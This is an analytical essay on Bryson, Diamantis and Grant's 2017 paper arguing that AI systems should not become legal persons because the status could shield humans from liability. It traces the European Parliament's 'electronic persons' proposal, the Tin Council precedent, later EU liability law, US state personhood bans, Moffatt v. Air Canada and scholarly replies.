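# Bryson, Diamantis and Grant's "Of, for, and by the people": AI legal personhood as a liability shield

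## The European Parliament's proposal for electronic persons, 2015 to February 2017

*Of, for, and by the people: the legal lacuna of synthetic persons* examines whether the law should make an AI system or a robot a legal person. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in September 2017. They conclude that lawmakers should not create such "synthetic persons", because humans could use them to escape responsibility for harm and no moral need justifies that risk.

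In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider giving the most advanced robots the status of "electronic persons". "Of, for, and by the people" responds to that proposal. The gap, or "lacuna", that concerns Bryson, Diamantis and Grant is a legal person that owes duties no one can enforce.

A legal person is any entity to which a legal system gives rights and duties. A bakery company, for example, can own an oven, hold a lease and owe damages to a customer who fell ill from its bread. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings, from artificial persons, such as the bakery company or a town council, which exist because the law provides for them.

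Most companies have limited liability, which means that owners can lose what they put in but do not normally owe the company's debts. If a baker invests €10,000 and her company fails owing a miller €50,000 for flour, the miller cannot ordinarily take her house. Courts make an exception for abuse, called veil piercing, in which a judge holds the people who own or control the legal person liable for its debts. If the baker had moved the company's money into her own account the week before the miller sued, she might well have to pay him herself.

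An artificial person can therefore owe a debt in place of the people behind it. This harms creditors only if the artificial person has no money, but then the harm is considerable. Much of the dispute over electronic persons is about whether a robot would have money to pay its debts.

### From working group to resolution

Academics had written about robots as legal persons for years before any legislature considered the idea. Bert-Jaap Koops, Mireille Hildebrandt and David-Olivier Jaquet-Chiffelle discussed rights for new kinds of entity in *Bridging the accountability gap* (2010). S. M. Solaiman compared robots with corporations, idols and chimpanzees in a 2017 article. Bryson and her co-authors took a two-part test from that article: a legal person must be able to know and exercise its rights, and it must be possible to apply the law's ordinary sanctions to it.

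The idea entered the Parliament through the Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on legal questions about robotics and AI on 20 January 2015. The group included members of the industry, internal market and employment committees and consulted outside experts. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through the Parliament. She presented her *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) on 31 May 2016. Members tabled 926 amendments, according to Parltrack, a website that compiles the Parliament's records. The committee approved a much revised text on 12 January 2017, by 17 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions, and tabled it on 27 January for a vote of the whole Parliament as Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The Parliament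 adopted it on 16 February, with some cuts, as the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

Most of the resolution is about subjects other than legal personality. Members asked for a register of advanced robots, suggested a European robotics agency, and discussed driverless cars, drones, care robots, surgery and the labour market. Liability takes up one group of recitals (the "whereas" clauses that give the Parliament's reasons) and eleven of the sixty-eight numbered paragraphs.

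### The liability problem as the Parliament saw it

Suppose a nursing home uses a robot to lift patients, and the robot adjusts its movements as it gains experience. If it drops someone after some months, who pays compensation?

European law in 2017 offered the patient two main routes. The first was a claim based on fault. According to the Parliament's recital AD, existing rules covered cases where the cause could be traced to a specific human, such as the manufacturer, operator, owner or user, who could have foreseen and avoided the robot's behaviour. If a nurse had ignored a warning light, the claim would be straightforward. The second route was the EU's 1985 product liability directive, which made producers liable for defective products. The patient did not have to prove carelessness, but did have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

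A learning robot could defeat both. The machine in the nursing home left the factory in good order and later learned the harmful movement from its own experience, so the patient may find no defect to point to. Nobody was careless either, because nobody foresaw the movement. In recital AI the Parliament traced the difficulty to robots that learn from "their own variable experience" and behave unpredictably as a result. In recital AF it concluded that the traditional rules would not make it possible to identify the party who must compensate the victim. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. The Parliament saw a similar gap in contract law for machines that choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude agreements.

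The liability gap is narrower than recital AF suggests. In recital AD, the Parliament conceded that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable, or liable without fault, for what a robot does. It noted in paragraph 54 that strict liability requires proof only of the damage and of a causal link to the robot's harmful functioning. A law that made nursing homes strictly liable for their lifting robots would give the patient someone to sue, whatever the robot had learned. In recital AH, the Parliament doubted whether strict liability is enough, but the reasons it gave concern the 1985 directive, which covers only manufacturing defects and requires proof from the victim. A legislature could change both rules without inventing a new kind of person. On this reading, the problem with learning robots is that legislators have not decided which human or company should bear the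 cost.

### What changed between the draft and the resolution

Delvaux's draft went further than anything the Parliament adopted. In May 2016 she wrote that the growing autonomy of robots "makes the ordinary rules on liability insufficient". She called for new rules on how a machine could be held partly or entirely responsible for its acts, and she called the question of a legal status for robots more and more urgent.

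By January 2017 the committee had turned the assertion into a question. In recital AB of the motion, which the Parliament later adopted word for word, the committee asked whether the ordinary rules are sufficient or whether new ones should clarify the liability of "various actors". It also removed the passage about holding the machine responsible and the language of urgency.

The older sentence, from the draft of the previous May, has nonetheless been mistaken for the committee's final position. The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* quoted the word "insufficient" in its account of the January vote, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant attribute the whole passage to the "Final Motion" in a footnote. The mistake is understandable because the committee did not soften everything. Under recital AF, the traditional rules still fail outright where a robot takes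 autonomous decisions, which is hard to reconcile with the open question in recital AB.

The clause on electronic persons went through a similar revision. Delvaux's draft proposed a status of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage, and applied it wherever robots make smart autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people. The committee added "in the long run" at the start and "possibly" in the second half, and removed the rights. The Parliament adopted the committee's version unchanged as paragraph 59(f), which describes "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

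Losing the rights matters more than gaining the two hedges, because an electronic person needs assets to pay compensation. Delvaux had imagined a compensation fund that could also handle investments, donations and payments to robots for their services. The committee deleted that idea too, so hastily that paragraph 59(b) still contains a "not only" with no "but also". Under the adopted wording, an electronic person owes compensation, but the clause does not specify what it may own.

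The revision to paragraph 56 bears most directly on the later argument. Under Delvaux's draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear, although a long "education" would increase the responsibility of its "teacher". The rule on autonomy would have given a manufacturer or owner a reason to present autonomy as protection from lawsuits. It comes close to a liability shield, a legal arrangement that protects people from claims for harm they caused or profited from. The committee reversed this rule, so that in the adopted text the trainer's responsibility increases with the robot's autonomy. The Parliament added that at least for the present "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

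### The options in paragraph 59

Electronic personality was the last of six items that the Parliament asked the Commission to explore when it assessed the impact of a future law:

- (a) compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, which producers or owners would take out as car owners do;
- (b) a compensation fund, whose role would go beyond paying for damage that no insurance covers;
- (c) limited liability for the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who pays into a compensation fund, or who joins with the others in insuring against the damage;
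- (d) a choice between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a separate fund for each category, and between a single fee at the time of sale and regular contributions over the robot's lifetime;
- (e) a registration number for each robot in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the limits on the fund's liability for property damage, and the names of the contributors;
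- (f) in the long run, the status of electronic person for at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots.

Items (a) to (e) form a scheme that works without item (f). The victim claims from an insurer or a fund, the register shows which one, and humans or companies supply the money. Item (c) limits the liability of the people behind the robot without involving an electronic person, but only if they pay into a fund or insurance that victims can claim from. The Parliament also restricted such limits in paragraph 52, under which a future law should not reduce the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm, except where the harm is to property. Delvaux's draft had made the same distinction more plainly, with the fund capping only claims for damaged property.

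The resolution provides no comparable mechanisms for item (f). The Parliament did not define "most sophisticated", and its general definition of a smart robot poorly suits the problem it wanted to solve. Paragraph 1 requires at least a minor physical support, which would leave out a program that trades shares or signs contracts from a server. It also treats the ability to learn as optional, although learning creates the gap. The annex, which lists what the Parliament wanted in the directive, includes compulsory insurance and a back-up fund but not electronic persons. The resolution as a whole makes it hard to conclude that the Parliament had decided to make robots legal persons, or was close to doing so.

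### The vote and its legal effect

Members seem to have fought hardest on the floor over money and jobs. Between the motion and the resolution, the Parliament removed a recital on taxing the work of robots, a call to debate a general basic income, and a seventh item in paragraph 59, which would have helped consumers to claim compensation collectively from manufacturers. Members took separate roll-call votes on recitals AB, AC, AD and AF, so the liability passages had opponents too, but all four recitals passed unchanged. Delvaux was bitter about the result, and in Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* (2017) she blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

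The resolution passed by a large majority, but the Parliament has published two counts of the final vote. In a press release that afternoon, the European Parliament (2017) gave 396 votes in favour, 123 against and 85 abstentions. The summary in its procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 in favour, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The first count is more likely to be right, because the press service issued it on the day of the vote and Agence Europe printed the same figures at once. The procedure file may contain the figures for a different roll call, since the Polish edition of the minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), lists twenty-eight on Delvaux's report, and only the last was on the resolution as a whole.

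Despite the name *Civil Law Rules*, the resolution that the majority passed was a non-binding request. It gave no robot a legal status and did not change the liability of any manufacturer or owner. The Parliament cannot ordinarily propose EU legislation. It can ask the Commission to do so, and the Commission may decline if it gives its reasons. The Parliament wanted a directive on robotics, but it asked the Commission only to "explore, analyse and consider" the options in paragraph 59, which included electronic personality. The EU later dropped the idea of electronic personality. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant knew in 2017 that the text was non-committal, but they wrote against it because a legislature had now listed electronic personality as a possible solution and they expected people to look for ways to exploit it.

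## The paper's argument, September 2017

*Of, for, and by the people* (2017) begins with what legal personality is and what legal systems are for, before turning to the harm that robots with legal personality could do. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant use "robot", "AI" and "synthetic person" interchangeably, so their conclusions cover programs on servers as well as machines with bodies. The Parliament's definition of a smart robot covered only machines with bodies.

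### Legal personality as a useful fiction

Legal systems treat a company as a person, though it is not literally one, so that it can sign contracts and be obliged to keep them. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant therefore call legal personality a fiction, which lawmakers grant for a purpose and not because they have discovered something about the entity's nature. Lawmakers have granted it to companies, rivers and idols, and have at times withheld it from human beings.

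One of the paper's examples is the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Several European states and Japan set it up by treaty in 1930 as a company limited by shares that was also a person under international law. The arrangement was new, and some participants doubted it was legally possible. They also gave the Bank a status under Swiss law, although Swiss law did not govern its most important business. In a later arbitration, one party argued that the Bank could not be an international person because part of its work was commercial. The tribunal rejected this in 2002 because states had accepted the Bank as an international person, whatever the nature of its work. By the same reasoning, a legislature could make a robot a legal person without first showing that the robot resembles one.

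Legal personality is also divisible into separate rights and duties. Children have fewer of both than adults, and American companies have most constitutional rights but cannot refuse to incriminate themselves at a criminal trial. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea to the UN in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). It advised that the UN could bring a claim against a state responsible for injury to one of its agents, but that the UN was not a state and did not have a state's rights and duties, because its own depended on its purposes and functions.

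A legislature that wanted to create electronic persons would therefore have to list their rights and duties individually. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant acknowledge that a full assessment would consider each one, but they want to raise "a cautionary flag" and mostly judge robot personality as a whole. This weakens their argument, because several of their objections would apply with less force, or not at all, to a robot that could hold an insurance policy and be sued but could not own anything else or sue anyone. Such a robot would still be a legal person by their definition.

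Rights and duties may also exist on paper but have no effect. Ecuador's constitution gives nature a right to "integral respect", which an ecosystem cannot defend in court. The constitution therefore lets anyone in Ecuador sue on nature's behalf, and in 2011 private citizens won a case against the provincial government of Loja over a road expansion that was damaging a watershed. An ecosystem is at least as helpless in court as a robot, so the case also shows that lawmakers can solve this problem if they plan for it.

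The International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion established that the UN could bring claims, but left open whether it had to answer for its own breaches. The court did not affirm that duty until 1999, in an opinion about a UN rapporteur's immunity from the Malaysian courts. According to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, there was still no reliable procedure for suing an international organisation in 2017. They describe the UN as "fully-financed but unaccountable", meaning that it has money but people it harms have no dependable way to claim any.

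### The purposes of law and the moral case

If legal personality is a tool, whether to give it to robots depends on what the tool is for. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant assign three purposes to human legal systems:

1. to further the material interests of the legal persons they recognise;
2. to enforce moral rights and obligations that are weighty enough;
3. to prefer the moral rights of human beings where equally weighty rights of two types of entity conflict.

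Bryson, Diamantis and Grant openly admit the preference for humans ("Yes, this is speciesism") and regard it as slight. It is a tie-breaker that would matter only if a robot had moral rights as weighty as a human's. The first purpose affects the result more because it covers only persons whom the law already recognises. Lawmakers deciding whether to recognise a robot as a legal person would therefore give no weight to its material interests, but full weight to the risks to people and companies.

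The second purpose could favour giving robots some legal rights. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant accept that this would serve the law's purposes if robots had moral rights or were on course to acquire them, but they doubt that either is the case. Philosophers do not agree on what gives any entity moral rights. Some propose consciousness, but they use the word in several senses, and some include the moral claim they want to prove in their definition. Whatever the right test is, there was no wide agreement in 2017 that any existing robot passed it.

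Their other reason is that humans can choose not to build machines that resemble human adults. Governments could ban such machines, as they might ban human cloning, or restrict them to small-scale work that no one could sell as a product. Even a robot with moral rights would not automatically qualify for legal personality, because lawmakers would still have to check whether its rights conflicted with those of existing persons.

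The argument from choice gives governments a reason to stop developers from building machines with moral rights, but it does not justify denying legal rights to such a machine if someone builds it anyway. Uncertainty about whether robots have moral rights is also not evidence that they have none. The moral argument supports only the conclusion that legislators were not obliged to make the robots of 2017 legal persons. That is enough for the next step, because the practical risks are decisive when there is no moral gain to weigh against them.

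### Robots as liability shields

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warn mainly that people will use an artificial person to escape the consequences of their actions. Suppose a robot in a nursing home is an electronic person, and it drops a patient. The patient has a claim against the robot, and the company that runs the home can argue that she has no claim against anyone else. If that argument succeeds and the robot has no money, she gets nothing. The three authors predict that people would design robots specifically for activities with a high legal risk.

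They contrast this with the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, which places legal duties on the people who use a weapon and never on the weapon. Those duties may become more demanding as the weapon becomes more autonomous, much as the Parliament wanted a trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's autonomy.

Courts can already remedy abuse of artificial persons by piercing the veil. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant illustrate this with a 1926 award about the Cayuga, one of the Iroquois nations. New York State had promised the "Cayuga Nation" $1,800 a year forever in exchange for land. The nation split between New York and Canada, the two groups fought on opposite sides in the War of 1812, and from 1811 New York paid only the Cayuga in the United States. Britain later claimed a share for those in Canada. The nation was a legal person under New York law but not under international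 law, so the tribunal looked behind it to "the human individuals who were the real beneficiaries" and awarded $100,000.

The award supports the argument less well than the quotation suggests. The tribunal looked behind the legal person to find out who should receive money, whereas a robot's victim needs a court to find someone who should pay. As Bryson, Diamantis and Grant stress, the arbitrators also had unusual freedom, because the treaty that appointed them required them to apply equity, meaning general principles of fairness, as well as international law. In a passage the paper leaves out, published in the United Nations' collection of arbitral awards, the arbitrators wrote that they did not need to rely on fairness, because the 1814 Treaty of Ghent already entitled the Canadian Cayuga to their share.

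### The International Tin Council

The International Tin Council is a more serious warning. Lord Oliver recounted its history in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989), in which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the creditors' claims. Twenty-three states and the European Economic Community belonged to the Council. It held a stock of tin and was supposed to buy more when the price fell below an agreed floor and sell when it rose above a ceiling. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant write that the states wanted to corner the market, but the treaty's stated purpose was to stabilise it for producers and consumers.

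When the price fell below the floor, the Council borrowed money to try to support it. On 24 October 1985 it announced that it could not pay its debts. A British minister put its gross commitments at more than £800 million (Hansard, *HC Deb 07 March 1986 vol 93 cc293-4W*). Mallory, in *Conduct Unbecoming*, gives its liabilities as £900 million.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant write that the creditors found "an empty shell". They add that no one could sue the Council in an English court, which is slightly too strong. The Council was immune from most lawsuits, but the immunity did not cover the enforcement of arbitration awards, and several brokers won awards against it, one of them for about £16 million. The Council did not pay. Most of the banks could not win such awards, because their loan contracts contained no arbitration clause. The paper also calls the Council "accountable but empty", which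 fits the brokers' position better, because arbitrators had confirmed the debt but the Council had no money.

The creditors then sued the member states. A 1972 government order had given the Council "the legal capacities of a body corporate", and the House of Lords held that this made it a legal person separate from its members. The Council alone had made the contracts, and only the parties to a contract are liable on it. The banks argued that international law made the members liable as well. The judges found no plausible evidence of such a rule, and they could not have enforced it anyway, because English courts do not enforce treaties that Parliament has not made part of English law. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret, since he thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice".

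The creditors eventually recovered some money. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant mention a diplomatic solution only as a possibility, but the Council approved a settlement of £182.5 million within three months of the judgment. Britain's share was capped at £31.79 million, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 16 January 1990 vol 165 c184W* (1990). The 36 creditors accepted slightly more than a third of what they had asked for, as The Northern Miner's *Metal snips Bougainville on care and maintenance* reported. They had to rely on the goodwill of governments, and a robot's victim could hardly expect similar goodwill from the robot's owner.

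### Whether the Tin Council gap would recur

The creditors lost because no rule made the member states liable, and a legislature can write such a rule. Lord Templeman noted in the judgment that Parliament "could have imposed some liability" on them, and Lord Oliver called it "irrefutable" that Parliament could create a legal person whose members owe its debts. A Scottish partnership, for example, is a legal person whose partners are still liable for its debts. English companies worked in a similar way under an Act of 1844. A law on electronic persons could likewise make the owner or manufacturer pay whatever the robot could not.

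Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would not dispute this, since they write that lawmakers considering a new kind of legal person must provide for the problem. Lawmakers failed to do so for the Tin Council. The 1972 order granted legal capacities in one short clause without mentioning the members' liability, and the judges refused to fill the gap. The Parliament's clause on electronic persons was about as brief. If a legislature had enacted it unchanged, a court might well have refused to add a rule on owners' liability too. The precedent is good evidence against careless drafting, but it does not show that every electronic person would be a liability shield.

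The case also concerned unpaid contracts, not injuries. Lord Templeman remarked that traders deal with a corporation at their peril if they do not ask its members for guarantees. A patient in a nursing home cannot ask a robot's owner for a guarantee before it lifts her, so an electronic person with no assets would be harsher on her than the Tin Council was on its bankers. But she might not need to sue on a contract. A lower court had allowed some claims against the British government to continue in tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence, and these were not part of the appeal. The judgment therefore leaves open whether the people behind an artificial person must answer for their own carelessness. An electronic person would shield a careless manufacturer only if the law that created it also removed the manufacturer's ordinary liability.

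A legislature could instead rely on veil piercing, but this would be a poor safeguard. Easterbrook and Fischel (1985), in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, wrote that piercing seems to happen "freakishly" and that, like lightning, "it is rare, severe, and unprincipled". They open the article with this remark, then argue that economics explains both limited liability and its exceptions, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant briefly acknowledge. Macey and Mitts (2014), in *The Three Justifications for Piercing the Corporate Veil*, also reject the view that courts pierce without principle, although they agree that courts do it reluctantly. The rarity matters more to a victim than the lack of principle, because she is better off with a statute that makes the owner liable in every case than with a remedy that judges reserve for exceptional ones.

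The precedents come mostly from international organisations, although readers could easily mistake the paper for an argument about shell companies. It uses companies mainly to show that legal personality is a fiction and that people can stand behind an artificial person. The choice of precedents may reflect the interests of Bryson's two co-authors, who are lawyers. In *How do we hold AI itself accountable*, Bryson (2018) wrote that they "had way more influence on the paper than I did", although the acknowledgements state that all three contributed equally.

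The Tin Council's creditors had trouble getting paid partly because its members were sovereign states that had made a treaty. A robot's owner would usually be a person or company that ordinary courts can order to pay, so in that respect an electronic person would be easier to deal with. Like the Council, though, it would be new, and judges would have few earlier cases to guide them.

### Robots with no one behind them

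Veil piercing and owner liability both depend on there being someone behind the artificial person, such as a company's shareholders and directors or the Tin Council's member states. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant point out that an advanced robot might have no human directing it after its creation. If it then injured someone, a court might find that it had not been following anyone's instructions.

The victim would have to sue the robot itself, and she would first need someone to answer the claim. The people who make up a company handle its lawsuits because they have an interest in the outcome, but an independent robot has no such people. It might one day be able to argue its own case, although the problem could well arise before then. It might hire a lawyer, but it would need money to pay one.

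A robot would also need money to pay damages. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant question what it would mean for a robot to own anything, and where its assets would come from. The law could require the robot's creators to fund an account for it, but the money could run out, and the robot would then in practice be free to violate people's rights. Courts have other ways to deal with a human who cannot pay, from an apology to prison, but the authors consider these unavailable, unsatisfying or ineffective for a robot. Designing robots to obey the law would reduce violations but not end them, because anyone who deals with other people will sometimes harm them by accident.

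The argument is weakest on money. A robot can empty an account by spending from it, but it cannot spend an insurance policy. The Parliament had listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund in the same paragraph as electronic persons, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant do not examine whether either would solve the problem. They mention insurance only in their conclusion, where they note that it covers floods and fires and that a dog's owner is liable for its bite. A legislature could apply both insurance and owner liability to robots, whether or not it also made them legal persons.

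Insurance would compensate the victim without punishing anyone, so it would not solve the problem of sanctions. Bryson later made deterrence central to her case. Even if no human directs a robot, somebody built it and put it into use, and somebody may be earning money from it. A law can make these people liable without proof that they instructed the robot, just as it can make a dog's owner liable for a bite he did not order.

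### From "careful planning" to "never"

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant end by describing the electronic person as a "legal black hole" that absorbs human responsibilities. They conclude that the law must ensure that synthetic entities "never become persons, either in law or fact". Earlier they are more cautious, writing that "very careful planning" might reveal ways to hold robots accountable and allowing that in theory the benefits could outweigh the drawbacks.

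These statements are hard to reconcile. If careful planning could work, the argument supports banning electronic persons only until the law settles who pays, who appears in court and who bears the sanction. A permanent ban needs a further premise, such as that legislators will predictably plan badly or that electronic persons offer nothing worth the risk. The history of the Tin Council and the UN gives some support to the first premise. On the second, the three authors examine the possible moral benefits in detail but hardly discuss the economic ones, which they dismiss as superficially attractive. Yet they say legal personality helped make companies "engines of economic progress", and legislators have kept it despite a long record of abuse. To justify a permanent ban, they would have to show that electronic persons could not bring benefits that likewise justify tolerating some abuse.

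## Bans, rulings and scholarly objections since 2018

Every legal system that has ruled on the question treats AI systems as objects, not legal persons, according to Alexander, Simon and Pinard's *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025). The EU reached this position by declining to act on the Parliament's 2017 suggestion of electronic personhood for robots. Four American states have gone further and passed statutes against AI personhood.

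### The EU after the 2017 resolution

In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the European Commission opposing electronic personhood for robots. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. They argued that robots, unlike companies, have no humans to represent and direct them. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had raised the same difficulty about robots that no human represents or directs.

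In September of that year, Bryson wrote that the Commission had not taken long to "consider and dismiss" the idea. She did not credit her paper with the decision. She also guessed, without offering evidence, that European carmakers had lobbied for electronic persons because they feared Apple and Google, which were rich enough to accept full liability for their driverless cars.

The Commission's expert group on liability gave fuller reasons in November 2019, in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*. The group concluded that the law did not need to make autonomous systems legal persons, because courts can generally trace the harm they cause to an existing person or company. Where courts cannot, the group preferred new duties for people and companies. It warned that giving an electronic person its own funds would in effect cap what victims could recover.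 Victims would then try to reach the people behind the robot, and courts would again have to decide whether to pierce the veil.

On 20 October 2020, in a resolution on civil liability for AI, the Parliament changed its position on electronic personality, which had been the last item on its 2017 list. Members now considered legal personality for AI systems unnecessary, since someone has nearly always built, deployed or interfered with a system that causes harm. They asked instead for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, backed by compulsory insurance, which had been the first item on the 2017 list.

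In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims prove fault, but it did not propose strict liability for operators. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

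The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It replaces the 1985 directive and covers software, including AI systems. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale, and they may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient dropped by a lifting robot that has learned a harmful movement will therefore have a better claim against the manufacturer than in 2017. The manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state excludes this defence. The patient's claim against the nursing home still depends on national law. The EU has narrowed but not closed the responsibility gap, and has done so without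 creating a new kind of legal person.

### American bans on AI personhood

Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes the first American bans on AI personhood, in Idaho and Utah, as reactions to campaigns for the personhood of animals, nature and sentient AI. Legislators in Washington State proposed a similar bill after voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The bill listed AI alongside atmospheric gases and the weather.

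Four states had enacted bans by 1 September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and legislators had introduced bills in twelve states since 2022. The four laws differ in their wording:

- Idaho (2022): AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements" "shall not be granted personhood", in the text that *Idaho Legislation* reproduces. A second sentence preserves the status of corporations.
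- North Dakota (2023): the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* removed AI from the general definition of "person". Legislators declared it an emergency measure, and it took effect on 12 April, according to the North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023).
- Utah (2024): under the Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant legal personhood to AI or recognise it. The same rule applies to ten other categories, among them plants, land and astronomical objects.
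- Tennessee (2026): the word "person" in the state's code does not include AI, algorithms, software, hardware or "any type of machine", according to the summary on FastDemocracy, a website that tracks bills.

Other counts differ, partly because Tennessee's law is recent. In April 2026, Liebman named only Idaho and Utah. In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending, although it had become law two months earlier. Oklahoma's House passed a ban by 94 votes to 2, but the bill stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio also has a bill, but in November Trau, in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (2026), thought the state was unlikely to pass any AI rules in 2026. The count therefore appears to be four as of early December.

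Sponsors give several reasons for the newer bills. Ohio's sponsor appealed to the doctrine that humans bear God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Bryson, Diamantis and Grant make a similar argument, but that doesn't show that he had read their paper.

The enacted laws do little about that worry, because they settle whether AI can be a person but do not make anyone liable for what it does. If a robot drops a patient in Utah, the nursing home cannot argue that the robot is a legal person and owes the damages. It could not have argued this before the ban either, because no American law made robots persons. The patient must still prove her case against the home or the manufacturer under the ordinary rules. The two policy researchers' post *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* also argues that the law can already hold several parties responsible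 and that a ban on AI personhood does not make any company more accountable.

A ban could still prevent future harm. American judges can develop the law through their decisions, and the bans stop them from recognising an AI system as a person before a legislature has decided who would pay for its mistakes. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, has challenged Utah's restriction on judges as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026.

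In his Regulatory Review essay, Tony Rost objects that the bans close the question permanently. This is too strong, since a later legislature can repeal them. But his remedy, a ban that expires after ten years unless legislators renew it, is sensible because it would prevent careless recognition now and force legislators to look at the evidence again. It would also fit the 2017 argument better than a ban with no expiry date, because Bryson and her co-authors allowed that careful planning might make robots accountable.

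State Representative Adrielle Camuel wants Kentucky law to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The second rule would mean that people could not escape responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). It would be useful even in a state that recognised electronic persons, because it concerns the human's liability and not the robot's status. But it covers only crimes, and most people injured by a robot will want compensation for an accident.

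### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can try to use an AI system to avoid liability even when the system is not a legal person. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. But Air Canada did not allow applications after travel and refused to refund the difference.

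Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the argument remarkable. He reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

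The case confirms that companies will try to blame their software, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant predicted. The decision-maker easily rejected the attempt, but a small-claims ruling does not bind other courts. Air Canada would have had a more credible argument if Canadian law had made the chatbot a legal person.

The airline might still have lost if its chatbot had been a legal person. If a human clerk had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would ordinarily have been liable, although a clerk is a legal person. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even when the employee is also liable. A legislature could apply this rule to electronic persons and the companies that use them.

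### Replies from company law

In June 2026, the University of Bath's research portal listed 259 citations for *Of, For, and By the People*, using SciVal data. Readers cannot tell from this count why scholars cite the paper. Jacob Turner and Simon Chesterman, two legal writers who disagree about electronic persons, both cite it on the liability shield.

Turner (2019), in *Robot Rules*, is more favourable to electronic persons. He shares the view that legal personality is a fiction that serves a society's aims, but thinks it could be an "elegant solution" to the difficulty of assigning responsibility for AI. He believes it would help if AI systems could hold assets and people could identify them, for example through a register. A victim would then know which robot to sue and have some prospect of payment.

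Turner uses company law to counter the liability-shield argument. In his notes on the argument, he cites the Tin Council case and *Petrodel Resources v. Prest* (2013), in which Lord Sumption of the UK Supreme Court defended companies' separate legal personality as "the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law". The comparison implies that someone who accepts companies as legal persons needs a further reason to reject electronic persons.

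*Prest* is an awkward authority for this purpose, because Lord Sumption also limited veil piercing to cases where someone uses a company to evade a legal obligation they already have. A nursing home that registered its robots as electronic persons before any accident would have no such obligation yet. It would be arranging for future liabilities to fall on another legal person, which company law generally permits. If legislators copied English company law for robots, they would also copy the liability shield, which judges could rarely remove.

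Chesterman agrees with Bryson, Diamantis and Grant that present AI systems should not be legal persons, but for somewhat different reasons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020) he argues that scholars often overstate the gaps in accountability that electronic persons would fill, because current law already makes someone responsible for most harm. Shifting part of that responsibility to an electronic person would give people an incentive to transfer risk to it. Companies create the same incentive, but legislators tolerate it because limited liability encourages investment.

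He also examines the obvious fix, which is to pay an electronic person's damages from a central fund. The victim would be compensated, but by something very like compulsory insurance, and the robot's personality would be "a mere formality". This is a better objection to electronic persons than the liability-shield argument, because it applies even to a well-drafted law. The robot's legal status does not help the victim whether or not the legislature provides insurance, since insurance would solve the problem by itself and an electronic person without it would have no money to pay her.

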